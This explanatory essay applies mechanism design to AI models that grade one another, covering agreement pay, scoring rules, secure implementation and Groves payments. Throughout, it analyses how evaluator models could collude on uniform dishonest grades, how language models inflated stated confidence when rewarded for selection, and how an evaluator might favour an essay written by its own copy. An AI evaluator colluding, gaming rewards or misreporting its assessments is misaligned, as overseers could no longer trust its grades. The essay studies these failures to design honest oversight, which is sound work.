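# Mechanism design for truthful reporting by AI evaluators that grade one another

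## What honest grading means in a game between AI evaluators

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules of a game that would produce it. It is usually applied to auctions, votes and public projects. In these settings, only the participants know some fact the designer needs, such as the most a bidder would pay, so the designer looks for rules under which participants do best by revealing it. Researchers now apply the same tools to AI systems that grade, such as a language model that marks another model's answer or a panel of models that rank one another.

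Such grades often have no answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) write in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that strong supervision for difficult tasks is often missing, especially for frontier models, and that models exploit the imperfect supervision that remains. If nobody can check an output directly, nobody can directly check its grade either. The designer can still compare reports from several evaluators and has some control over the reward each one receives. Honest grading also matters for safety. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* that some alignment proposals rely on AI systems monitoring one another, and asks how to stop a monitor and the system it watches from colluding.

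### The game

Two or more evaluators look at the same item. Each receives a signal, which is whatever it privately observes about the item's quality, and submits a grade, which may differ from the signal. A mechanism is a rule, announced beforehand by the designer, that uses all the grades to determine each evaluator's reward and a decision about the item, such as whether to release it. A strategy assigns a grade to every signal the evaluator might receive, and the honest strategy is to report the signal itself. An honest grade can still be wrong, as when an evaluator misreads a proof and reports its misreading.

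In a small example, two evaluators grade items pass or fail. Both see a pass on 40% of items, and both see a fail on another 40%. They disagree on the other 20%, with only the first seeing a pass on 10% and only the second on 10%. Each evaluator therefore sees a pass on half of all items. An evaluator that sees a pass can calculate that its peer also saw one with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If it sees a fail, the probability that its peer saw a pass is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

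It is less obvious what it means to reward an AI system. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer two readings. On the literal one, a model's preferences are its training rewards. But those rewards are a mix of next-token prediction and later adjustments, so it is hard to tell what the finished model pursues. The other reading comes from revealed preference in economics. If a model's choices are coherent and stable, an observer can describe them as if the model maximized some utility function, and "AI preferences" is then shorthand for coherent behaviour.

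A mechanism could succeed on one reading and fail on the other, because the two make different demands. If the reward is a training signal, the model need not understand the game, but training must push it towards honest grading. Qiu and colleagues therefore translate their incentive guarantee into a claim that honest policies are locally optimal. If the reward enters a utility that the model already has, the model must understand the rule well enough to respond to it, and must care about the score.

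### Agreement pay

The simplest mechanism, which economists call output agreement, gives an evaluator a reward of 1 if its grade matches its peer's and 0 otherwise. In the pass/fail example, each evaluator has four deterministic strategies: report its signal honestly, always say pass, always say fail, or report the opposite of its signal. The table gives an evaluator's expected reward when it plays the row strategy and its peer plays the column strategy.

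| | Peer honest | Peer always says pass | Peer always says fail | Peer inverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always pass | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always fail | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An evaluator with an honest peer earns 0.8 by being honest and at most 0.5 with any other strategy, so when both are honest, neither gains by changing its strategy alone. But if its peer always says "pass", an evaluator does best by always saying "pass" too. Each then earns 1, the maximum reward, compared with 0.8 when both are honest. With each of the four strategies, if both evaluators use it, neither gains by switching alone.

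Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, state the condition under which honesty is an equilibrium when evaluators are paid for agreeing: whatever an evaluator sees, it must think its peer is more likely to have seen the same thing than the opposite. But evaluators who coordinate on a single report collect the maximum payment whether or not this condition holds. More sophisticated payment rules do not necessarily solve this problem. For the classic peer-prediction method with two signals, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that the truthful equilibrium typically does not have the highest expected payoff.

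Frongillo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that evaluators who start out honest will stay honest. Suppose each evaluator sees a fine-grained quality score, the sum of a part that everyone shares and private noise (both standard normal), and the designer asks for "high" whenever the score exceeds 0.1. An evaluator that sees 0.11 ought to say "high". But because some of its score is probably noise, it gives its peer only about a 48% chance of landing above 0.1, so "low" has the higher expected reward. Once evaluators near the line switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13. Evaluators just above the new line then have the same incentive to switch, and the threshold keeps climbing until everyone says "low" about everything. In this example, only a threshold of exactly zero avoids the drift, and even the smallest error starts it.

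### Dominance, equilibrium and implementation

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other evaluators report. It is strictly dominant if it always does better, and only weakly dominant if ties can occur. Ties matter because they can make dishonest strategies dominant too. If every report earns a flat reward of 0.5, for example, honesty and always saying "pass" are both weakly dominant.

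A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition than a strictly dominant strategy. It is a set of strategies, one per evaluator, from which no evaluator gains by changing only its own. The basic concept assumes that players know one another's private information. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player knows only its own signal, holds beliefs about the others' signals, and maximizes its expected reward given those beliefs. Suppose two evaluators are each rewarded 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing, and one saw a pass where the other saw a fail. If both know this, honest reports earn them nothing and either could earn 1 by switching, so honesty is not a Nash equilibrium. If each knows only its own signal, honesty has an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for switching, so it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A strictly dominant strategy would be an equilibrium under either assumption.

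Both equilibrium concepts consider only deviations by one player at a time, which may be the wrong test for AI systems. Two copies of one model could plausibly switch together from honest grading to "always pass", which would raise each copy's payoff from 0.8 to 1. UK AISI lists the choice of solution concept for AI systems as an open problem, because these systems may be able to show one another their code or reasoning and so commit to actions more credibly than people can.

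The designer's aims can be written as a social choice function, which assigns the right outcome to every combination of the participants' true preferences. The idea carries over loosely to graders, although they have observations instead of preferences, and that difference matters a good deal. Suppose the designer of the pass/fail game wants to release an item only when both evaluators saw a pass. If both are honest, every decision is right. If both always say pass, every item is released and 60% of the decisions are wrong. If both invert their signals, the designer releases exactly the items that both evaluators saw fail, and 80% of the decisions are wrong, but each evaluator still earns 0.8, the same as for honesty.

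Agreement pay therefore gives partial implementation of the target in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one equilibrium produces the right decisions. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to do so. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, make the same distinction for dominant strategies. A social choice function is strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone when the designer asks for preferences and applies the function. This guarantees one good equilibrium in dominant strategies, but other dominant strategies and other Nash equilibria may still lead to the wrong outcome.

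Double implementation closes more of these gaps by requiring one mechanism to fully implement the same target under two equilibrium concepts. Saijo and colleagues credit the idea to the economist Eric Maskin, and their own version, secure implementation, pairs dominant strategies with Nash equilibrium. Without a dominant strategy, a player's best move depends on guesses about everyone else, and the players may fail to settle on any equilibrium. Bayesian implementation usually also requires the designer to know the players' shared prior beliefs, a demanding requirement when the players are neural networks. Dominant strategies avoid both problems, and the Nash requirement rules out the bad equilibria that dominant strategies alone would allow. Such a mechanism exists only for some targets.

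### Paying for a stated probability

A grade can also be a probability, such as "80% likely to be correct", and scoring rules are the standard way to reward honesty in that case. A scoring rule sets the reward based on the stated probability and the actual result. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if stating their true belief maximizes a forecaster's expected score, and as strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower one.

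The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. One version gives a score of 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the item turns out correct and 0 if not. Suppose an evaluator believes the probability is 0.8. If it states 0.8, it scores 0.96 when the item is correct and 0.36 when it is not, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. If it states 1, it scores 1 or 0, with an expected score of 0.80. If it states 0.5, it scores 0.75 either way. In general, its expected score is 0.84 − (r − 0.8)², which falls by the square of the difference between its stated probability and its belief.

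Other rules that look just as sensible can fail to elicit an evaluator's true belief. Suppose an evaluator reports probability r that an item is correct, and the rule pays r if it is correct and 1 − r if it is not. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.8 expects 0.2 + 0.6r, which is highest at r = 1, so it does best by claiming certainty. A rule that pays 1 whenever the result reported as more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper. It pays the same for a report of 0.51 as for 0.99, so the designer learns only which side of one half the belief falls on.

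When someone eventually checks the item, a strictly proper score makes honesty strictly dominant for an evaluator that maximizes only its score, because the score doesn't depend on peers' reports. Without a check, the designer can use a peer's report in place of the result, and peer prediction developed from this substitution. The evaluator is then forecasting its peer's report. If the peer always reports a pass, the best forecast is a certain pass, whatever the evaluator saw. Honesty is therefore no longer dominant but only an equilibrium, in which each evaluator does best by being honest if its peers are honest too.

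### What the evaluator wants

All of this assumed, as is normal in the field, that an evaluator cares only about its reward. *Information Elicitation for Bayesian Auctions* (2017) notes that information elicitation, unlike an auction, has no allocations or prices, and a player's utility equals its reward. An evaluator that cares only about reward is easy to steer because its only motives to lie are those the payment rule creates. But it also has no separate motive to be honest, so when a truthful report and a false one earn the same reward, it has no reason to choose the truthful one.

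Other evaluators care about the decision. Suppose one of the two pass/fail evaluators gets a private bonus B whenever the item is released, and its peer is honest. If the evaluator sees a fail, it earns 0.8 by reporting it. Saying pass instead earns 0.2 for the chance of agreement plus 0.2B for the chance of release, so it lies only if B exceeds 3. If the bonus comes when the designer holds the item back, an evaluator that sees a pass earns 0.8 + 0.2B by saying pass and 0.2 + B by saying fail, so it lies once B exceeds 0.75. The thresholds differ because a single fail is enough to hold the item back. How much bias a mechanism can tolerate therefore depends on how the designer uses the grades as well as how it rewards them.

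Honesty is even harder to maintain when evaluators state probabilities. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that report confidence in their own contributions to a platform, which then selects the highest. A proper score keeps such an agent honest only if the score is its sole reward. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.80 and the cutoff for selection is 0.85. Overstating by 0.05 lowers its expected quadratic score by 0.05² = 0.0025, so a selection benefit of 0.01 outweighs the loss. The agent gets the full benefit on reaching the cutoff, while the penalty shrinks with the square of the distance. So for any fixed weight on the score, an agent whose belief is close enough below the cutoff gains by overstating it. Language models behaved much as this predicts. When only selection was rewarded, they stated confidence 0.218 higher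 on average than under a neutral request.

One remedy is to cancel the agents' outside interest. Bergemann and colleagues consider a case where two agents each prefer a high action whatever the state of the world, but the human wants it only when both agents have seen a favourable signal. The mechanism subtracts each agent's value for the high action and adds a quadratic score for how well its report predicts the other's. Whichever signal an agent saw, it then scores 2/9 of a point more by reporting honestly than by lying, before any scaling up. The subtraction works only because the designer knows what the agents want and what each type of agent believes about the other, which are strong assumptions about a system whose preferences are opaque.

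An evaluator may also be under evaluation itself. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) consider students who mark one another's homework and separate two rewards. Each student receives a homework grade, which depends on other students' reports, and a grade for marking, called the meta-grade, which depends on the student's own reports. If the two are kept separate, the marker can be treated as a reward-only evaluator. Ranking the students combines them, since a student can move up by marking a rival down. AI evaluation tends to combine them too. In the scheme of Qiu and colleagues, each model earns points when its answer helps a separate model predict what the other participants answered, and the points are then used to rank the participants. Their theorem assumes that a model's payoff is its own points, so it does not directly apply to a model that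 aims to rank first.

### Preferences and observations

Economists use the word "signal" for two kinds of private information. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) gives as examples a bidder's valuation of the item for sale and a participant's knowledge of whether the item is authentic. Implementation theory, the field of Saijo and colleagues, mostly concerns the first kind, whereas peer prediction and grading concern the second.

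The research note *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents* describes a hypothetical conversation steered jointly by several chatbots, each with a private reward function that may be sinister. It examines whether a bidding scheme could make them reveal their goals. Because this is a question about preferences, the natural starting point is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others. Two evaluators grading a proof pose a different problem, because nobody needs to know what outcome they want for it.

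Results about eliciting preferences do not automatically apply to eliciting signals, or vice versa. An evaluator that cares only about reward prefers more of it whether it saw a pass or a fail. Its preferences therefore don't depend on the item's quality, and a theorem about mapping true preferences to right outcomes doesn't help elicit what it saw. The signal does change the evaluator's belief about its peer, which is 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a fail, and peer prediction relies entirely on that difference. Conversely, a peer-prediction guarantee that equates utility with reward does not cover an evaluator that wants the item released.

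A designer also can't simply combine the two solutions. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) considers participants who have both private preferences and private observations. If only the preferences are private, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves-type payments lead to the efficient outcome, and if only the observations are private, a generalized version does. For the case where both are private, the paper gives a two-agent example in which no mechanism that relies only on the participants' messages can reach the efficient outcome in posterior equilibrium, a stricter standard than Bayesian Nash.

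Grading without an answer key also requires one evaluator's signal to be informative about another's, a condition that has no counterpart when the private information is a preference. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to elicit honest grades in which the quantity used for scoring was, by construction, independent of the grader's own signal. A constant report then does at least as well as an honest one. The same happens in the pass/fail example if all four pairs of signals have probability 0.25. Expected agreement pay against an honest peer is then 0.5, whatever the evaluator saw and whatever it reports.

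## Secure implementation: honesty is dominant and no bad Nash equilibrium exists

Implementation theory deals with agents that care about the outcome itself. Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, grade an essay from 0 to 10. A would most like the essay to get a 4, B a 6 and C an 8, and each likes a final grade less the further it is from its favourite. The designer asks all three for their favourites and uses the median (the middle report) as the final grade. If all three report honestly, the essay gets a 6.

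Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. If A's preferred grade is 4 and B and C report 6 and 8, A can change the median only by reporting more than 6, which moves it further from 4. In general, misreporting can move the median away from an evaluator's preferred grade but never closer to it.

But suppose all three report 9. The final grade is then 9, which is higher than any of them wants, and no evaluator can change it alone because the other two reports keep the median at 9. This is a Nash equilibrium, and there is one like it for every grade on the scale. In a 2003 draft of their paper, Saijo and colleagues give this example for voting and find similar bad equilibria in well-known strategy-proof rules for auctions, public projects and cost sharing. These equilibria can exist even when honesty is dominant, because dominance means only that honesty is never worse than lying. When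 B and C both report 9, the final grade is 9 whether A reports 4 or 9, so A has no incentive to switch to an honest report.

Rafael Repullo concluded in 1985 that designers should give up on dominant strategies and aim for Nash or Bayesian Nash implementation. Saijo and colleagues require implementation in both dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium, building on the double implementation that Maskin introduced in an unpublished 1979 paper.

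Under their definition, a mechanism securely implements a social choice function f if, for every combination u of true preferences, at least one profile of dominant strategies leads to the right outcome f(u), and so does every Nash equilibrium. There can be many Nash equilibria, as long as they all produce that outcome. If an agent has several dominant strategies and picks an untruthful one, the outcome is still f(u) as long as the other agents also play dominant strategies, because any profile of dominant strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

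### The rectangular property

Only strategy-proof functions can pass this test. Suppose some mechanism gives every agent a dominant strategy, and these strategies produce the outcomes f prescribes. If the designer instead asks for preferences and applies f directly, an agent that lies gets what it would have got in the original mechanism by playing the dominant strategy for the preferences it reported. That was never better than playing its own dominant strategy, so reporting truthfully is dominant.

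The median rule shows that strategy-proofness is not enough. The missing condition is easiest to see with two agents, whose true preferences are u₁ and u₂ and whose false reports are u₁′ and u₂′. Each cell of the square gives the outcome for one combination of reports.

| | Agent 1 reports u₁ (true) | Agent 1 reports u₁′ (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 reports u₂′ (false) | f(u₁, u₂′) | f(u₁′, u₂′) |
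| Agent 2 reports u₂ (true) | f(u₁, u₂) | f(u₁′, u₂) |

Suppose agent 1 is indifferent between the two outcomes in the top row, and agent 2 is indifferent between the two in the right-hand column. The rectangular property then requires the top-right outcome, where both lie, to be the same as the bottom-left outcome, where both are honest. For any number of agents, it requires that if uᵢ(f(uᵢ, u′₋ᵢ)) = uᵢ(f(u′)) for every agent i, then f(u′) = f(u). Here u′ is the false profile, and u′₋ᵢ is the part that comes from everyone except i.

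Saijo and colleagues prove that a social choice function is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property.

The property is necessary for security. Suppose a direct mechanism is secure and the two indifferences hold. Truth is dominant, so it is a best reply for agent 1 when agent 2 reports u₂′. The lie u₁′ does equally well, so it is also a best reply. By the same reasoning, u₂′ is a best reply for agent 2 when agent 1 reports u₁′. The two lies are therefore a Nash equilibrium when the true preferences are u₁ and u₂. A secure mechanism gives the right outcome in every Nash equilibrium, so f(u₁′, u₂′) must equal f(u₁, u₂). The argument also works for mechanisms that use messages other than preferences, if each report in the square is replaced by the dominant message of an agent with those preferences.

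Conversely, suppose f is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property, and the designer asks agents directly for their preferences. Let the reports u′ be a Nash equilibrium when the true preferences are u. Holding the others' reports fixed, each agent does at least as well with its report in u′ as with the truth, because u′ is an equilibrium, and at least as well with the truth, because f is strategy-proof. Every agent is therefore indifferent between the two, so the rectangular property gives f(u′) = f(u). Every equilibrium thus leads to the right outcome.

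Under a secure rule, whenever false reports lead to a wrong outcome, at least one agent would gain by reporting truthfully instead. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, report that Olivier Bochet and Norovsambuu Tumennasan call this requirement resilience and found that exactly the securely implementable functions satisfy it. The median rule fails this requirement because no evaluator gains by changing its report when everyone says 9.

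### No need for a cleverer game

For some social choice functions, asking for preferences directly does not achieve full implementation in dominant strategies, but a more complicated mechanism does. Saijo and colleagues show that this cannot happen with secure implementation. If any mechanism securely implements a social choice function f, then f must be strategy-proof and rectangular, and the direct mechanism securely implements it too. So if a designer finds a bad equilibrium in a strategy-proof direct mechanism, no other mechanism can securely implement the same function, and the designer has to change either the function or the implementation standard.

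Mizukami and Wakayama (2008), in *Secure Implementation: An Alternative Characterization*, use this result to restate the concept without mentioning dominance. Secure implementation is Nash implementation by the direct mechanism, with the added requirement that honesty is always an equilibrium. Dominance follows because any reports the others make would be honest for some preferences. If honesty is a best reply to honest opponents whatever their preferences, it is a best reply to every combination of reports.

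They also argue that a secure mechanism helps agents coordinate. When agents know one another's preferences and all equilibria lead to the same outcome, the honest equilibrium stands out and can serve as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Honesty stands out much less if some dishonest equilibrium is better for everyone, as "always pass" was under agreement pay.

### Non-bossiness and joint lies

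The rectangular property combines two simpler conditions. One is non-bossiness, which means that no agent can change the outcome without changing its own utility. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, violates this condition. Suppose two bidders value an object at 10 and 5. If the lower bidder bids 8 instead of 5, it still loses and pays nothing, but the winner now pays 8.

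The rectangular property implies non-bossiness. If only one agent lies and the lie leaves its utility unchanged, then every agent is indifferent between its report and the truth, because the others are already reporting truthfully. The rectangular property then implies that the lie did not change the outcome.

The other condition, the outcome-rectangular property, concerns lies that matter only in combination. If no agent can change the outcome of a false profile by switching to the truth alone, then the outcome must also stay the same when all agents switch together. The median rule is non-bossy but violates this condition. When all three evaluators report 9, the grade stays at 9 if any one of them switches to the truth, but it drops to 6 if all three do.

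Together the two conditions imply the rectangular property. If each agent is indifferent between its lie and the truth, non-bossiness means that the outcome stays the same when any one agent switches to the truth, and the outcome-rectangular property then means that it also stays the same when all of them switch at once.

Full implementation in dominant strategies needs much less. Saijo and colleagues show that the direct mechanism achieves it if and only if f is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy. Weak non-bossiness means that any lie that can change the outcome must also change the liar's utility for at least some reports by the others. The auction and the median rule both pass this weaker test. In the auction, for example, a bidder with a value of 5 that bids 8 loses money if its rival bids 6, because it wins and pays 6. Both rules are therefore sound if agents can be relied on to play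 dominant strategies. Otherwise, agents may end up in one of the bad Nash equilibria that both rules have.

### A secure rule for three evaluators

Suppose the designer uses the mean of the three reports instead of the median, and each evaluator's loss is the squared distance between the final grade and its favourite grade. At a final grade of 6, A loses 4, B loses 0 and C loses 4. The mean of the favourites, 6, minimises the total loss, so it is best for a designer who wants to satisfy all three as well as possible.

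Using the mean on its own gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate. If B and C report 6 and 8, A does best by reporting 0, which lowers the final grade to 4.67 and A's loss from 4 to 0.44.

A Groves payment removes this temptation by charging each evaluator the losses of the other two, calculated from what those two reported. The table shows what A gets when B and C report 6 and 8.

| A reports | Final grade | A's own loss | Charge for B's loss | Charge for C's loss | A's payoff |
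|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 11.11 | −13.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −11 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | −11 |

A's loss plus its charge equals the group's total loss, which is the sum of the squared distances from the final grade to A's true favourite and the other two's reported favourites. This total is smallest when the final grade is the mean of those three numbers, which is the grade A gets by reporting its true favourite. If A's report is off by d, the final grade moves by d/3 and the total rises by 3(d/3)² = d²/3. Reporting 1 instead of 4 therefore raises the total by 3²/3 = 3, which lowers A's payoff from −8 to −11.

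Every lie lowers A's payoff by an amount that does not depend on what B and C report, so honesty is always A's only best reply. The same calculation applies to B and C. In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best reply, so the only equilibrium is the one in which all three are honest. The rectangular property holds because no evaluator is ever indifferent between the truth and a lie. The secure mechanism in the laboratory tests of *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) was a two-person mechanism of this kind.

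But the incentive to be honest weakens as the group grows. With n evaluators, one that misreports by d loses d²/n, so with thirty evaluators A would lose only 0.3 by reporting 1 instead of 4. Honesty is still strictly dominant, but a much smaller outside interest could outweigh the loss from lying.

The charges can look harsh, since all three evaluators end up with −8 under honest reports and the mechanism collects 16 in total. The designer can add to each Groves payment any amount that does not depend on the evaluator's own report, without changing which report is best for that evaluator. One choice is to refund each evaluator the loss the others would have had without it. Without A, the final grade would be 7 and B and C would lose 1 each, so A gets back 2 of its charge of 4. B gets back its whole charge of 8, because the grade would be 6 with or without it. This refund gives the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves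 mechanism. Saijo and colleagues show that, with squared losses, every version of the Groves payment makes the mean secure.

The payments also depend on the designer knowing how much evaluators care about the grade. In the model of Saijo and colleagues, the designer knows the form of each agent's valuation and lacks only one number, here the favourite grade. Suppose A minds a wrong grade twice as much as the designer assumes, so its loss is twice the squared distance. A's best report against reports of 6 and 8 is then 2.5 instead of 4.

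### How far the example extends

Squared losses are convenient but not necessary for secure implementation. Saijo and colleagues consider decisions that vary continuously, such as the size of a public project, where each agent's value is a smooth, concave function of the decision and a single interior decision gives the highest total value. A rule that chooses this decision and uses Groves payments is secure if and only if no agent can change anyone's payment without also changing the decision. This condition holds for single-peaked preferences in general, and when agents differ only in how strongly they value a public good. But for yes-or-no decisions, no rule that maximizes total value is secure.

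Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that, in many such settings, every strategy-proof rule that maximizes total value has to use these payments.

Honesty need not be strictly dominant for a rule to be secure. In another example from Saijo and colleagues, agents divide a cake that some value more than others. The rule gives larger shares to those who value cake more, and an agent with a very low value may get none. If that agent reports a slightly different low value, it still gets none and makes the same payment, so it does equally well by lying or telling the truth. This tie doesn't make the rule insecure if the lie also leaves everyone else's cake and payments unchanged, as it does when the extra amount in the Groves payment is a constant.

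The same example becomes insecure if agents' values can differ so much that one agent might get the whole cake. One agent can then exaggerate and take everything while the others report very low values. No agent gains by changing its report alone, even if an equal division would have been right. No single lie here is bossy, so the rule is insecure only because it violates the outcome-rectangular property.

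### Uncertainty, chance and collusion

Nash equilibrium assumes that the evaluators know one another's preferences, which is rarely realistic. Saijo and colleagues show that secure rules do not need this assumption. If f is strategy-proof and rectangular, every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism gives the right outcome in every state that all the evaluators consider possible, whatever they believe about one another and even if their beliefs differ.

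The proof follows the earlier one but uses average payoffs. In equilibrium, an agent's strategy does at least as well as honesty on average, given its beliefs. By strategy-proofness, honesty does at least as well in every case. So the two must tie in every case to which the agent assigns positive probability, and the rectangular property then ensures the right outcome. The designer doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs. Many other mechanisms require such knowledge, such as Roger Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction, which sets its reserve price from the distribution of bidders' values.

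The converse also holds. If the designer wants one mechanism that works for all possible beliefs, including cases where the agents know everything about one another, then secure implementation requires the same two conditions. Both are still necessary if the designer wants every equilibrium to produce the right outcome but only needs honesty to be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. *Robust and secure implementation* (Adachi, 2014) proves that secure implementation is equivalent to full robust implementation, a demanding standard from Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, if each agent's preferences depend only on its own private information.

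Random strategies do not create bad equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends a report to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. Two copies of a model that see the same random number could play this way. Saijo and colleagues extend their characterization to these equilibria and to mixed strategies, in which each agent randomizes independently. In equilibrium, following the recommendation does at least as well on average as reporting truthfully. Because honesty is dominant, reporting truthfully does at least as well in every case, so the two tie whenever the recommendation occurs.

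All these guarantees cover only one deviation at a time, and agents that can make binding agreements may do better by lying together. In the three-evaluator example, suppose A, B and C agree to report 5.5. Nobody then reports any loss, so there are no charges. Their payoffs rise from −8 each to −2.25, −0.25 and −6.25, but the final grade is wrong. This is not an equilibrium, since A would gain another 0.75 by secretly reporting 4. But a mechanism that relies on that temptation gives little protection against evaluators that can verify one another's reports or run on the same weights.

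### Is the standard too strict?

Few rules that don't use Groves payments are secure. For example, in markets where each person starts with one house and the rule reassigns the houses, the only efficient secure rules let people choose one after another, though earlier choices may determine who goes next. Velez and Brown argue that requiring secure implementation rules out good rules because of equilibria that nobody is likely to play. They count only equilibria that players could approach while choosing reports with higher expected payoffs more often than reports with lower ones, a pattern that fits much of the data from laboratory games.

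Under this restriction, everyone plays a dominant strategy at least some of the time. If evaluators report whole grades from 0 to 10, each must report honestly at least one time in eleven. That is enough to break the equilibrium in which everyone says 9. Sometimes B and C will both be honest and report 6 and 8. The final grade is then 8 if A says 9, but 6 if A says 4. Saying 9 now gives A a worse result, so A stops doing it. B stops for the same reason, because A and C will sometimes honestly report 4 and 8. Once A and B are honest, the median is 6 even if C keeps saying 9.

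For this smaller set of equilibria, Velez and Brown prove that the direct mechanism works under every common prior if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. The outcome-rectangular property is no longer necessary, so the median rule passes. If the agents consider every combination of preferences possible, weak non-bossiness is enough, and the second-price auction passes too.

Whether AI evaluators leave a bad equilibrium depends on whether they sometimes report honestly. The evidence that players do so comes from humans, who experiment and make mistakes. A language model that has learned in training to always answer 9 does neither, and three such models could stay in the bad equilibrium indefinitely. A designer who cannot rule this out has a reason to insist on the stricter standard.

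### What the mechanism elicits

The mean with Groves payments gets each evaluator to report the final grade it most wants, which may differ from its honest opinion of the essay. If A thinks the essay deserves a 4 but wants it to get a 9, perhaps because another copy of A wrote it, then reporting 9 is A's strictly dominant strategy. In implementation theory, that report counts as truthful because it matches A's preference. It matches A's assessment only if A wants the essay to get the grade A thinks it deserves.

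Even an unbiased evaluator may not fit the model. Saijo and colleagues assume private values, which means that an agent's preferences do not depend on what the others know. An evaluator that wants an accurate grade usually violates this assumption, because learning what its peers saw would change the grade it prefers. Suppose A saw signs of a 4 but believes that the best estimate of the essay's quality is the average of what all three evaluators saw. If A knew that the others had seen a 6 and an 8, it would prefer a grade of 6, and if they reported honestly, it would report 6 instead of the 4 it observed. If A does not know what they saw, it does not know which grade it prefers, and the theorem does not apply.

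## Pass/fail verdicts, missing payments and evaluators who want only reward

The secure rule for three evaluators works only if the grade can take any value, payments matter to the evaluators, and they care what the grade is. Many grading systems fail at least one of these conditions.

### Pass/fail verdicts

Suppose two evaluators jointly decide whether to approve an item. Approval is worth +1 to each and rejection is worth 0, but the designer doesn't know this. The designer uses the pivotal mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971. Each evaluator reports what approval is worth to it, and the designer approves the item if the two reports add up to zero or more. An evaluator pays the absolute value of its peer's report if that report alone would have led to the opposite decision, and otherwise pays nothing. The table gives one evaluator's payoff.

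| Evaluator reports | Peer reports +1 | Peer reports −10 |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1 | −9 |
| +1 (honest) | 1 | 0 |
| −10 | −1 | 0 |

Honesty does at least as well as the alternatives in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. But suppose both evaluators report −10. The designer rejects the item and each evaluator gets 0. If one of them switches to its honest report of +1, the total is −9 and the item is still rejected. To get the item approved, it would have to report at least +10, and it would then pay 10 for an approval worth 1. Neither evaluator gains by deviating, so an item that both wanted to approve stays rejected.

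Any two reports of −1 or lower form a bad equilibrium of this kind. In their 2003 draft, Saijo and colleagues also consider a project worth 5 to one agent and −4 to the other. It should go ahead because the total is positive, but small lies are enough to produce a bad equilibrium here too. If the first agent reports 4 and the second reports −5, the total is −1 and the project fails, yet neither agent can do better by changing its report alone.

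A different payment scheme would not help. Saijo and colleagues prove that when the decision is yes or no and an agent's value can be any number, no mechanism securely implements a surplus-maximizing rule, which approves exactly when the true values sum to more than zero. This holds even if the designer can pay out or collect any amount.

Suppose the two evaluators who value approval at +1 each report −1.1, which would be just enough to get the item rejected if the other were honest. If both lie and one then switches to the truth, the total is −0.1, so the designer still rejects the item. That evaluator's payment cannot change either, because if two reports led to the same decision but different payments, an evaluator whose honest report was the worse-paid one would lie, and honesty would not be dominant. Each evaluator is therefore indifferent between its lie and the truth. Since the truth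 is a best reply, so is the lie, and the two lies form an equilibrium with the wrong decision. With more evaluators, two can lie in this way while the rest are honest.

On a continuous scale, every change in a report moves the grade a little, so the mean with Groves payments could make every lie reduce the evaluator's payoff. A pass/fail verdict changes only when the reports cross the threshold. Approving the item with some probability doesn't restore the continuous case, because an evaluator's value is proportional to that probability. An evaluator that values approval at +1 values a 50% chance of it at 0.5, so the total value is still highest at a probability of 0 or 1.

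Choosing one of two candidates is also a discrete decision. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an object at 7 and 5. If the lower-value bidder bids 8 and the other bids 3, the wrong bidder wins and pays 3. The other bidder would have to pay 8 to win an object it values at 7, so it has no reason to bid higher.

A designer with a more modest target can still have a secure rule. Under the veto rule of Saijo and colleagues, each agent says yes or no, and a single no blocks the project. In equilibrium, no project that an agent dislikes goes ahead, because that agent can always stop it. But if everyone says no to a project that everyone wants, nobody can reverse the decision alone. The rule is secure only because rejection is always an acceptable outcome under its target. Such a target may be reasonable when approving a dangerous system would be much worse than holding back a safe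 one.

### Voting without payments

Groves payments require something that evaluators value and the designer can take away. During training, the designer can subtract from a model's reward. A designer who only queries finished models may have nothing comparable to take away, and then has to rely on a voting rule.

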